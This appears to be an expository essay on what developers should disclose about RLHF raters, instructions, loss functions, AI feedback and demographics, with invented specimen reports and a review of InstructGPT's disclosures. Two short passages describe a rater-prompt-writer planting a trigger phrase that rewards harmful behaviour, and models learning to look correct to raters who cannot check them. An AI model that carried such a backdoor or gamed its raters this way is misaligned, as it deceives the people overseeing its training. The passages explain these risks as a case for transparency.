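Casper and colleagues argue that outsiders need to know how a developer selected and trained its raters, because raters may be malicious, unrepresentative or unable to do the task. Selection can also favour people who think like the developer's staff. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI, by its own 2022 description, chose raters partly for their agreement with its researchers' judgments. A useful entry would give the test that candidates took, the pass mark, and the make-up of the pool before and after selection. It would also state which of Coyne's three roles the raters had (extension, evidence or authority) and include the full guidelines. In 2023 Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions affects the results, and outsiders can't do that research on guidelines they haven't seen.

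The choice of examples can limit what even a varied pool of raters contributes. An Indonesian rater who judges answers about American tax forms all day adds little information about Indonesian norms. Casper and colleagues want developers to explain how they chose examples so that outsiders can check whether the examples resemble real use and include enough attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A report would need to give the number of prompts by language and broad topic, and the share that came from users, raters, staff and other models. If the public supplied prompts, it should also describe the safeguards against sabotage. Someone who can both write prompts and rate the answers could train the model to misbehave on cue by rewarding harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears.

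To understand the type of feedback, readers would need to know the exact question raters were asked, the scale they used, and whether they could call a tie. The word "comparisons" isn't precise enough. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, the scale alone made a difference.

They would also need to know what the raters could see. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it looked as though it was grasping the object. A chatbot can similarly learn to sound right to raters who can't check its claims. Even with no time limit, people evaluating a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors in another study that Casper and colleagues cite. The report should specify whether raters could search the web, run code or consult an expert.

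Casper and colleagues ask developers to disclose their quality checks and a measure of how consistently raters agreed. High agreement could mean that the task was clear or that the developer had already removed the people who disagreed, so the report should give agreement figures from before and after any removals. It should also explain how raters were paid, because those who earn a fixed amount per example have a reason to rush. Some may hand the work to a chatbot, in which case part of the company's "human feedback" comes from a model.

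The table below shows two ways to report the same stage. All of the entries are invented.

| Subject | Vague entry (invented) | Useful entry (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | We work with a diverse group of skilled raters. | Two vendors recruited 2,000 raters. We removed 300 who agreed with our staff on fewer than 70% of 150 test comparisons. Appendix A describes the pool before and after. |
| Instructions | Raters follow detailed guidelines on helpfulness and safety. | Appendix B contains the guidelines that raters received, including a change we made in May. If a helpful answer breaks a safety rule, raters must choose the other one. |
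| Examples | Our prompts cover a broad range of real-world topics. | We used 400,000 prompts: 60% from users who had opted in, 30% from raters and 10% from staff. 82% were in English. |
| Feedback | Raters compare the quality of responses. | Raters chose the better of two answers and marked it "slightly" or "much" better. They could search the web but could not call a tie. |
| Quality | We apply rigorous quality controls. | Three raters judged each of 100,000 prompts, and all three agreed on 55% of them. One rater judged each of the rest. We kept every judgment. |

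The right-hand column, unlike the left, includes enough detail for a reader to criticise the training process. The developer removed 15 per cent of its raters for disagreeing with its staff. It collected 600,000 judgments, but only 72,000 prompts were in languages other than English. Three quarters of all prompts had a single judge, so nobody can tell whether other raters would have disagreed about them. A reader might conclude that the pool was too narrow or the screening too strict.

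### Turning judgments into a training signal

The formula that Casper and colleagues want developers to disclose is the loss function, which measures how badly the reward model's predictions fit the raters' choices. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the total loss as small as possible. For a choice between two answers, a common version is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

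Here P is the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer X a 73 per cent chance of winning, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chooses X and 1.31 when the rater chooses the other answer.

The name of the formula isn't enough, because its effect depends on which judgments go into it. Take again the pool that prefers X to Y 60 per cent of the time, and suppose that five raters chosen at random judge each of many such pairs. The developer might keep every judgment, keep only the majority verdict for each pair, or keep only the pairs on which all five agreed:

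| What the developer keeps | How often X wins | Score gap, r(X) − r(Y) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judgment | 60% | 0.41 | 100% |
| Majority verdicts | 68% | 0.77 | 100% |
| Unanimous verdicts | 88% | 2.03 | 9% |

The same choices by the same raters can therefore produce a score gap five times as large under one rule as under another. Yet a developer could truthfully describe training under any of the three rules as using the preferences of five raters per comparison. To be useful, the entry has to state which rule was used and how many judgments it discarded.

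Casper and colleagues also ask whether the developer modelled disagreement as noise, meaning random error around a single correct answer. That assumption can lead a reward model to capture the majority's preferences and suppress everyone else's. Researchers have proposed reward models that allow for several sets of preferences. A developer using one would need to explain how many sets it included and how it chose between them when the chatbot had to give one answer.

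Next, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores. Casper and colleagues write the goal as the reward model's score plus another term, which typically penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The weaker the penalty, the more the ratings can change the model. The disclosure list has no item for the penalty's strength. Outsiders would learn little from the raw number, because it depends on the scale of the scores, but comparing the model's answers before and after this stage would show how much the ratings changed the model.

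Developers that use Direct Preference Optimization would report the loss function and the starting model, and mark the reward-model fields as not applicable. Developers that train models on tasks with checkable answers would instead report where the tasks and tests came from and how they looked for cheating.

### When the judge is a model

Casper and colleagues wrote their list for human feedback, and it has no item for AI feedback. The Index partly covers this with two indicators on synthetic (model-generated) data. Developers must name their main sources and give the purpose of each. IBM named five models, including Mixtral and Phi models from other companies, and said it used the data to teach reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness, among other things.

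Wan and colleagues define a source of synthetic data as any non-human mechanism that generates data. This could include a model that picks the better of two answers, since its choice is also data. In their sample answers, however, models only write text, and humans choose between the candidates. A reporting standard would need to include model judgments explicitly, or developers could reasonably leave them out.

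A full entry would identify the exact version of the judging model and the fraction of all judgments it made. If a model made 80 per cent of them, the demographics of the human raters apply only to the other 20 per cent. Readers would also need the exact text given to the judge, because small differences in it can change the outcome. For example, when a user asks how to tell her parents that she is leaving their religion, one principle might favour honesty and another family harmony. A judge told to weigh both could choose differently from one given a single principle, picked at random for each comparison.

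The developer should report how often the judge agreed with people, and break the figure down by group. An overall rate could look good while the judge did badly for minorities, as happened with the instruction-tuned judges in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*.

Some of the written principles are already public, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules. OpenAI has changed the Spec substantially since the first version in 2024, in response to users' needs, new capabilities and public feedback. A training report would have to identify which version applied at each stage, because the one on the website may be newer than the model.

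Publishing the principles doesn't show how a developer used them in training. The developer could publish one document and give a shorter set of rules to the model that judges answers. In Anthropic's case, a full account would include the stages at which a model judged answers against the constitution, whether that model was given the whole text or extracts, and what happened when its judgment differed from a human rater's.

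The report should also list how many people wrote or approved the principles, their jobs, and the outside experts they consulted. If ten employees in one city decided the wording, that would matter more than the nationalities of the few remaining raters.

Companies can also ask the public to comment. For an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. The company compared their views with the Model Spec, found that the two largely agreed, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

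The number of participants isn't enough to judge a consultation like this. If 1,000 participants were split equally among 20 countries, each country would have only 50, and the margin of error for one country on a yes-or-no question would be about 14 percentage points. General agreement could also hide one group's strong objections to the few rules that affect it most. A report would need to explain how the company recruited people, in which countries and languages, and what it asked them. It should also list the changes they proposed and the company's reasons for rejecting any of them. If the company can reject proposals, it is using the public as a source of evidence and shouldn't imply that the public decided.

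### Test results and later changes

Casper and colleagues want developers to test both the reward model and the finished model, and to include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The basic test of a reward model is whether it predicts judgments that weren't in its training data. Here too, an average can hide poor results for one group. If the model predicts 75 per cent of judgments correctly overall, and one group supplied a tenth of them, its accuracy could be 77 per cent for everyone else but only 57 per cent for that group, not much better than tossing a coin.

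Results from before and after each training stage would help outsiders find the cause of a problem. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. They say the exact cause is unclear, though the selection of raters may have contributed. With these results, researchers could at least tell whether a bias appeared when the model learned from example answers, from human raters or from AI feedback.

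The developer also has to explain how it ran the tests. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google compared its Gemini model directly with GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemini was given 32 examples and a prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4 was given five examples and a standard prompt. Tests of cultural values would have the same problem if one company asked its questions in English and another used each country's own language.

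A report published on release day can soon be out of date, because the company may retrain the model on new data. That data can include users' "thumbs up" and "thumbs down" ratings, which come from a self-selected group of people. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers would keep updating, focused on what a system optimises for and why. It gives the example of navigation apps, where the same traffic model will suggest different routes depending on whether it minimises travel time or fuel use. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents reward reports as a third kind of document, alongside datasheets and model cards.

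Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why issuing a new model card after each update isn't enough. Successive updates can undo earlier efforts to reduce harm or to spread benefits more evenly, so developers need to track their effects over time. Model cards don't record why the designers chose a training method, what they expected from it, and what evidence would change their minds. And customers often reach a model through an interface that stays the same when the model behind it changes.

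The most distinctive of these ideas is that designers should commit to their expectations in advance. A hypothetical entry might read: "We are adding users' ratings to the training data and expect more helpful answers. If the rate at which the model agrees with users' false statements rises by more than 2 percentage points, we will remove the ratings." Outsiders could later check whether the company kept its word. Gilbert and colleagues completed a Reward Report for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, and example reports for systems that play games, recommend films and control traffic. Explanations like these are harder to compare between companies than numbers are, so they would supplement the fixed fields of a standard report.

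### A standard form and access to data

Bommasani and colleagues based their proposal on the transparency reports that social media companies publish about matters such as government requests to remove posts. They want AI developers to publish regular reports in one place, with a clear structure and enough context for non-specialists. Social media companies had often chosen their own questions and calculations, so they could leave out unflattering subjects and readers couldn't compare the results. Under the proposal, outsiders would choose the questions, every AI developer would answer the same ones, and each figure would come with an explanation of how it was calculated.

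The European Union's requirement that large platforms report their content moderators by language shows the benefit of fixed questions. X, formerly Twitter, had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several other languages. X could have accurately said that it moderated content in many languages without revealing this disparity. A count of raters by language could reveal similar disparities in AI training.

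Bommasani and colleagues would let companies decline to answer because of cost, legal risk or competition, but would keep the blank field in the report and encourage the company to explain it. Companies that do answer may use the same words for different things, and developers describe their data pipelines so differently that two answers about where human labour enters may not be comparable. A standard would need to define terms such as "rater" and "judgment" before asking for numbers. None of the six government policies that Bommasani and colleagues examined required any disclosure about data labour.

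However detailed it is, a report remains the developer's own description of its data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, separate descriptions of data from access to it, and divide the two into five levels. They wrote about training data in general, but the levels also work for raters' judgments:

| Level | What outsiders receive | Example for raters' judgments |
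|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the contents and processing | Number of judgments, languages, rules for discarding data |
| 1b. Supply chain information | A description of who produced the data and how | Vendors, contracts, workers' pay |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer about whether the data includes a given item | Whether the developer trained on a particular conversation |
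| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | A random sample of judgments, with each rater's country |
| 2c. Full access | All of the data | Every judgment |

Shen and colleagues match each aim of transparency with the least disclosure that would serve it. Someone who wants to choose a service that pays its data workers fairly needs supply chain information. Someone who wants assurance that a company collected data from varied sources can also rely on descriptions. But to evaluate how representative the data is, an auditor needs full access to it or a large enough random sample.

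Nearly all the items on Casper and colleagues' list, and all the invented entries above, are descriptions. If true, they would give people much of what they need to hold a company accountable for its choices. A claim that the raters represent many cultures also requires a sample of their judgments. If a group supplied 10 per cent of the labels, about 3,500 randomly chosen judgments would be enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point. The company could show the sample privately to auditors, as Casper and colleagues suggest for sensitive details.

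Even with full access to the judgments, an auditor would need to know how much weight each one had in training. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give extra weight to under-represented views during training, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. If a group supplied 10 per cent of the judgments and the developer counted each one three times, the group would have 25 per cent of the influence on the reward model.

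## What would a report on the raters contain?

Several years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers designed forms for describing the people who label data. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that every language dataset come with a short description of the people behind it. For annotators, the fields are age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, and training in linguistics or another relevant subject. The same fields apply to whoever wrote the annotation guidelines, so a company using the form for RLHF would have to describe its policy staff as well as its contractors.

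Bender and Friedman filled in the form for a set of about 19,000 tweets that annotators had checked for hate speech. Sixteen annotators were experts with years of experience as activists, and the form gives their ages, genders, ethnicities, native languages and social class. The other 1,065 were crowd workers, and nothing was known about them except where they lived. The entry is therefore detailed for only 1.5 per cent of the annotators. The class figures for the experts add up to 14 people, with no explanation for the other two.

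McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, expanded the form to include the number of annotators and their proficiency in the language they are judging. They also want separate figures for each role, the dates of the work, and a note on whether people reported their own traits or someone estimated them. If a program produced some of the labels, they want the dataset's creators to describe the people behind that program's training data where they can. For AI feedback, this would mean describing the raters who helped train the judging model.

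Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, wrote 25 questions for anyone who collects data from crowd workers. They cover five subjects:

- Task: What exact instructions did annotators receive? What did the developer assume about them, and did it warn them of any risks?
- Selection: Did the developer seek out some perspectives or screen out others? Does the pool include the communities that the model may affect?
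- Platform: Which platform did the developer use, and why? How could workers communicate with it, and how much did they earn?
- Analysis: How did the developer define and check quality? Did it look for patterns in the disagreements? How do individual answers relate to the final labels?
- Release: Could the judgments become outdated? Can annotators withdraw their data?

Díaz and colleagues answer the questions for an imaginary project on toxic tweets. The developer recruits people who have experienced online harassment and rejects anyone who fails to label certain tweets as toxic. Both decisions would affect the labels, but a table of raters' ages and ethnicities would not show either one.

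Developers also have to decide how much of the raters' work to release. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) distinguish four levels of detail: only the final label for each item, the percentage of annotators who chose each label, every annotator's labels under an anonymous number, and those individual labels with the annotator's demographics. They urge developers to release individual labels, to add demographics when they can do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited annotators and assigned work to them.

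Academic papers rarely report nearly this much. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave the source of the annotators for 90 per cent of tasks and the number of items for 86 per cent, but the annotators' language proficiency for only 24 per cent and any training they received for 19 per cent. Researchers who used people to evaluate a model reported less than those building a dataset.

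### Recruitment and screening

The report should begin with where the raters came from and who dropped out. Developers may know very little about this. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people in the US who had hired workers for AI projects through online platforms, usually Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many assumed their workers were "the general public". One had "no idea" who they were. Another pictured people on disability benefits, because a few such workers had been in touch, but realised they were probably a minority.

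Crowd workers are not representative of the public. Díaz and colleagues cite research that found more than 60 per cent of US crowd workers were women, while in most other countries the majority were men. A developer that moved work from the US to another country could therefore change the gender balance of its raters without intending to.

The people whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed used proxies instead of asking workers about themselves. One posted tasks during working hours in Britain, Australia and the US to find workers from those countries, then guessed their ethnic backgrounds from their writing. Many filtered workers by approval rating, the share of a person's past work that clients had accepted. One required 95 per cent, another 98 and a third 99, so the same worker could qualify for one interviewee's tasks but not another's.

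These filters can also remove people for their opinions. Some interviewees rejected answers that differed from the majority's. A worker with unusual views could lose approval points this way and then fail the filter for later jobs. The screening entry should therefore cover the platform's or vendor's filters as well as the developer's own, with numbers for each country.

### Country and language

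"Country" can mean where raters live, where they grew up or which passport they hold. A Nigerian nurse living in Manchester could be counted under either Nigeria or the UK. Taubenfeld and colleagues' text refers to raters from the United Kingdom, but their table of nationalities has rows only for England, the US and "other", so a reader can't tell which row includes any Scottish raters. The simplest solution is to report country of residence and country of upbringing separately, and to explain how the developer checked them. One of Rothschild and colleagues' interviewees knew that workers could fake their location with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere.

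A report needs at least three entries on language: the raters' first languages, the languages in which they judged answers, and any other language they needed to get the job. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows why the last one matters. It presents Community Alignment, a public set of preference data from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Outside India, the annotators were native speakers of their country's main language. However, they had to read instructions and write feedback in English, and the vendor screened for some knowledge of it. A table listing only "Portuguese" for the Brazilian annotators would omit this requirement. The paper acknowledges that the results may not represent people in places where nobody speaks English.

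### Traits that don't cross borders

Ethnic categories are hard to compare between countries. Brazil's census category *parda*, for people of mixed ancestry, has no close equivalent in the US census. In everyday speech, British people usually use "Asian" for people with roots in South Asia, while Americans often use it for people with roots in East Asia. In India, a reader may learn more from raters' caste and religion than from British or American ethnic categories. A person's majority or minority status can also change between countries, as when a Turkish speaker moves from Ankara to Berlin.

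Class has the same problem. Bender and Friedman's example assigned experts to classes by income, but an income that is modest in Copenhagen would be high in Nairobi. Political labels also vary in meaning, since "liberal" suggests the left in the US and often the free-market right in Europe. If a company added up such answers from 20 countries, the totals would look precise but group together people who have little in common.

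McMillan-Major and Bender recommend categories that suit the local context, as determined by the community, but readers then can't add up figures from different places. In Díaz and colleagues' imaginary project, the developer sets targets for gender and age but not for race, because its annotators live in several regions. A workable report might have two layers. The first would contain the few traits that can be compared reasonably well, such as age, country and first language. The second would give ethnicity, religion and class by country, using local categories, and record whether a rater belongs to a local minority.

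Some useful traits aren't demographic. Beliefs can predict ratings better than race or gender, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting political orientation for subjective tasks, along with age, gender, and countries of residence and origin. They checked 72 tasks by hand and found none that included the annotators' political orientation.

The report should include the wording of each demographic question and who saw the answers. Raters who think they could lose work over their answers may not answer truthfully, so it also matters whether the vendor asked before or after hiring them. If raters didn't provide a trait, McMillan-Major and Bender prefer estimating it from surveys of a similar population over using software that guesses gender from names.

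A table of rater demographics needs a separate row for refusals. Suppose that 20 per cent of raters decline to state their religion, and that 40 per cent of those who answer are Muslim. The true share of Muslims could be anywhere from 32 per cent, if none of those who declined are Muslim, to 52 per cent, if all of them are. A company that reports only the 40 per cent hides this range. Missing answers are easy to overlook. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' data, the age groups contain about 2 per cent fewer ratings than the nationality groups, with no explanation.

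### Instructions, pay and conditions

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* includes the full instructions for Community Alignment, which told annotators to use only their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. A company that wants raters to apply its policies would tell them the opposite. In Coyne's examples of wording for different roles, raters asked "Which best fits company policy?" act as an extension of the staff, while raters asked whether the system should be able to produce an answer have a say in the decision.

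Even clear instructions may not be enough. Díaz and colleagues note that workers often see the client as better informed and try to guess what it wants, especially when they know little about the purpose of the task. Readers therefore need to know what the developer told raters about that purpose, and whether raters could ask questions or dispute a rejection. In one survey Díaz and colleagues cite, 94 per cent of crowd workers had had work rejected or had not been paid for it.

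Pay also affects who takes the job. Eleven of Rothschild and colleagues' interviewees paid their local minimum wage for the time they thought the task would take, and another 11 picked an amount that felt right. An advertised rate overstates earnings when workers spend unpaid time finding and qualifying for tasks. Díaz and colleagues cite a report in which workers did 18 minutes of unpaid work for every paid hour, which would reduce a rate of $10 an hour to about $7.70.

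For Community Alignment, the vendor set hourly rates of $28 to $90, depending on country and education. These rates are generous for crowd work, but a single range doesn't show what people in each country earned. A better entry would give median hourly earnings by country, in local currency, counting unpaid time. It would also cover the raters' exposure to disturbing material and the support they received, because people who judge harmful answers may spend hours reading about abuse.

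### Counting labels as well as people

Some raters do far more work than others. The typical Community Alignment annotator completed 26 conversations, while the busiest completed 249. An older public dataset from Anthropic is more lopsided. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 28 of the dataset's 115 annotators supplied most of the preference data. Even an accurate description of all 115 would mostly describe people who had little influence on the result.

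The report therefore needs label shares as well as headcounts. Taubenfeld and colleagues' table gives the label shares for their 550 raters. Its rows add up to about 55 per cent of the ratings for people from the US and 39 per cent for people from England. The table doesn't include the number of raters in each group, which readers also need, because a share that came from only three people would mostly reflect their habits.

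One way to summarise how far a pool is from its target is the total variation distance. If pᵢ is group i's share of the pool and qᵢ its share of the target population, then

distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The formula adds the absolute differences between the actual and target shares and halves the total. The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the pool and the target have no groups in common. It equals the fraction of the pool that would have to change groups to match the target.

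Suppose a developer wants equal representation of countries A and B, but 40 per cent of its raters come from A and the rest from B. Each country is 10 percentage points from its target, so the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. If each rater from A produces six times as many labels as each rater from B, raters from A supply 80 per cent of the labels. Measured by labels, each country is then 30 points from its target, and the distance is 0.30.

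A developer going by headcount would also wrongly conclude that it needs more people from A, which already supplies four fifths of the judgments. If the developer gives some judgments extra weight in training, it should calculate the distance from the weighted shares.

A low distance can still hide gaps, because it depends on which groups the developer compares. If a target population has equal numbers of young men, young women, older men and older women, a pool of half young women and half older men would have a distance of 0 for both gender and age. For the four combined groups, the distance would be 0.50, because the pool has no young men or older women. The distance can also vary by subject. A pool may be balanced overall even though nearly all its judgments about religion come from one country.

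### Representative of whom?

The distance means little until the developer names the population it is trying to match. The table below compares the same pool with four target populations. Country A has 40 per cent of the raters in the pool and 80 per cent of the labels. All the figures are invented.

| Target population | Country A's share of the target | Distance by raters | Distance by labels |
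|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries equally | 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The chatbot's users | 75% | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Speakers of its main language | 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All adults | 25% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Measured by labels, the pool is close to the chatbot's users and far from the adult population. If a company could choose its target after seeing these results, it would probably choose users and report a distance of 0.05.

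There is a reasonable case for that choice, since users receive the answers. But it can be self-fulfilling. If a chatbot gives poor advice to people in country B, few of them will use it, so the target will require few raters from B and the advice will stay poor.

Raters have to be able to read the answers they rate, so speakers of a language are a natural group to recruit for a model's answers in that language. That group is still broad, and French speakers in Lyon and Kinshasa may disagree about what a daughter owes her parents. Unless the developer also sets the share of raters from each country, the vendor can recruit speakers wherever it is easiest.

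All adults is the broadest of these targets, and it fits a company that claims to serve humanity. It also includes people who don't use a model but are affected by it, such as a tenant whose landlord gets advice from a chatbot. Díaz and colleagues' question about affected communities also supports this target. For a worldwide model, however, more than a third of the judgments would have to come from India and China, even if the company doesn't offer its product in one of them.

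The best target depends partly on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. Customers are a sensible target if the company wants to know what its customers find offensive, but not if it says that the raters decide on behalf of the public. A reporting standard could let companies choose the target as long as they name it before recruitment begins, or it could require them to report distances for all of these populations.

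### Agreement within and between groups

Companies often report the rate of agreement among raters as a sign of quality. Coyne argues that this makes sense when there is a right answer, or when all the raters are trying to apply the same policy. It makes much less sense when the raters are supposed to represent a divided public, because accurate ratings would then reflect the public's disagreements.

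Breaking the figure down by group helps to distinguish confusion from a real difference in views. Take again groups A and B, whose members prefer answer X to answer Y 70 per cent and 20 per cent of the time. The chance that two raters make the same choice depends on where they come from:

| Pair of raters | How often they agree |
|---|---|
| Both from group A | 58% |
| Both from group B | 68% |
| One from each group | 38% |
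| Any two from an evenly divided pool | about 50% |

The first three figures show that members of each group agree with one another more often than with the other group. A reader who saw only the last figure might conclude that the raters were choosing at random. To calculate the first three, a developer needs several people from each group to judge the same answers. Community Alignment includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten annotators judged. Collecting ten judgments on every prompt would be expensive, but a developer could do it for a random sample.

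The report should also include how often each group's judgments matched the final label. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured this in existing datasets using Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For labels of disgust in online comments, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3 against the majority label. In a dataset on positive and negative sentiment, White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a small but statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. A low score is a reason to investigate, but it can also come from careless work, so it doesn't prove that the majority label excluded a genuine difference of opinion.

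The last entry covers how the developer merged conflicting judgments, including ties and neutral answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues let raters say that two options were about the same, and counted each such answer as half a vote for each option. Raters gave this answer 7 per cent of the time. Another developer might discard these answers, which would remove the judgments of people who thought both options were acceptable.

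### A specimen report

The one-page report below is invented, including the developer, the raters and every figure. The developer recruited raters in exact proportion to its users in three countries, so the distance from its target is 0 by headcount, but it is 0.20 by labels because the American raters produced many more labels per person. During screening, Indian and Brazilian applicants failed an English-language test far more often than Americans did.

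| Field | Entry (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Role of raters | Evidence of what our users prefer. Our staff may overrule them. |
| Target population | Adult users: US 40%, India 40%, Brazil 20%. We set this target before recruitment. |
| Recruitment | One vendor advertised online between January and March. |
| Screening | Everyone took a test in English. US: 500 applied, 440 passed, 400 remained after quality checks. India: 750, 480, 400. Brazil: 350, 230, 200. |
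| Label share | 500,000 judgments. US 60%, India 24%, Brazil 16%. The busiest tenth of raters supplied 45%. |
| Distance from target | By raters: 0. By labels: 0.20. |
| Language of judgments | English 76%, Portuguese 14%, Hindi 10%. |
| Gender, by labels | Men 49%, women 44%, another gender 1%, declined to answer 6%. |
| Age, by labels | 18–34: 58%. 35–54: 30%. 55 and over: 7%. Declined to answer: 5%. |
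| Ethnicity and religion | Annex A has a table for each country, in local categories. Raters answered after we hired them, and 22% declined to state their religion. |
| Instructions | "Choose the answer you would rather receive." Annex B has the full text and describes the six employees who wrote it. |
| Median hourly pay, including unpaid time | US $21, India ₹420, Brazil R$38. |
| Conditions | Raters could skip disturbing material without losing pay and could appeal against rejected work. |
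| Agreement | Ten raters judged each of 20,000 prompts. Pairs from the same country agreed 68% of the time, and pairs from different countries 61%. One rater judged each of the other 300,000 prompts. |
| Merging | We kept every judgment and gave each one equal weight. |
| Match with the reward model | It predicted 76% of US judgments, 69% of Brazilian and 66% of Indian. |
| AI feedback | A model made a further 2 million judgments, 80% of the total. |
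| Not known | Raters' politics, which we did not ask about, and the first languages of raters in India, which the vendor did not record. |

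## What have developers disclosed so far?

OpenAI once published many of the facts in the specimen report. Its 2022 paper introducing InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, described how the company chose the people who judged the model's answers, what work they did and how often they agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less about raters in the training summaries for their current models.

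### The people who trained InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing website Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. OpenAI gave applicants a screening test to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. It trained the people it selected, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI revised the instructions during the project as it received feedback and better understood what it wanted to measure.

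The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, so the rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. If 40 people shared the work equally, each supplied at least 5,000 comparisons, or 2.5 per cent of the total, so one person's habits could have had a noticeable effect.

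Ouyang and colleagues also published the reward model's loss function. It averages over all the comparisons from a prompt, so a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. Outsiders can use this to work out how much weight each judgment had.

OpenAI changed its instructions to contractors between training and testing. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, contractors were to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore prefer one answer in training and the other in testing without changing their values. OpenAI also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because contractors had to speculate too much about how people would use it. It instead asked more specific questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected class.

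Pairs of contractors agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider this high for such a complex task, and note that researchers on an earlier project agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. But the figure could arise either if about 84 per cent of contractors favoured the same answer in every comparison, or if they were unanimous on 45 per cent of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. Their backgrounds could matter much more in the second case.

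OpenAI then tested whether the model had learned only the tastes of these people. It hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and kept their judgments out of training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the older model it was built from, about as often as the first group did. In another test, OpenAI split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' judgments at a time and tested them on the fifth's. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of judgments by people whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent of those by people in the held-out group.

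So one contractor's judgments predicted another's fairly well, at least for the requests customers made in 2022. About 57 per cent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where culture may affect the answer less than in advice about religion or family. The result is also weak evidence about people whom the two vendors would never have recruited. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what the model should do.

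### Two surveys of labellers

OpenAI asked its InstructGPT contractors to fill in a voluntary, anonymous survey about their backgrounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces the results, in which 52.6 per cent of respondents were Southeast Asian and 31.6 per cent were White. These percentages fit 10 and 6 people out of 19, or 20 and 12 out of 38. If 19 of the 40 contractors answered, the Southeast Asian share of all 40 could have been between 25 and 78 per cent, depending on the backgrounds of those who skipped the survey.

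*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), about a model that writes summaries, includes a survey of 21 labellers from an earlier OpenAI pool, who were more likely to be White and American than the later labellers. The 21 labellers also answered anonymously, and OpenAI told them that the survey would not affect hiring or firing. The samples are too small to establish a trend, but they suggest that the make-up of OpenAI's raters changed a great deal within two years, which outsiders would have had little chance of noticing without the two surveys.

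The 2020 paper also contains an early version of the argument for representative raters. It argues that when people may disagree about a task, the labellers should include members of the groups that the model will affect. For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead tried to select labellers who could recognise other groups' preferences. This is cheaper than recruiting from every group, but it depends on how well the contractors guess those preferences. A contractor in Manila, for example, might not know that a joke would offend people in Lagos.

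The finished model produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was not significantly better on two standard tests of social bias. These tests measure stereotyping, not whether answers suit people from different cultures, so they can't show whether the screening worked. Ouyang and colleagues write that the method aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", rather than with human values in general.

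Other developers' requirements also narrowed the pool of labellers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) says labellers were generally expected to be well educated and have excellent English, and gives Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, as an example. Researchers sometimes narrowed the pool further by choosing the best-performing labellers, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters".

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose in 2026

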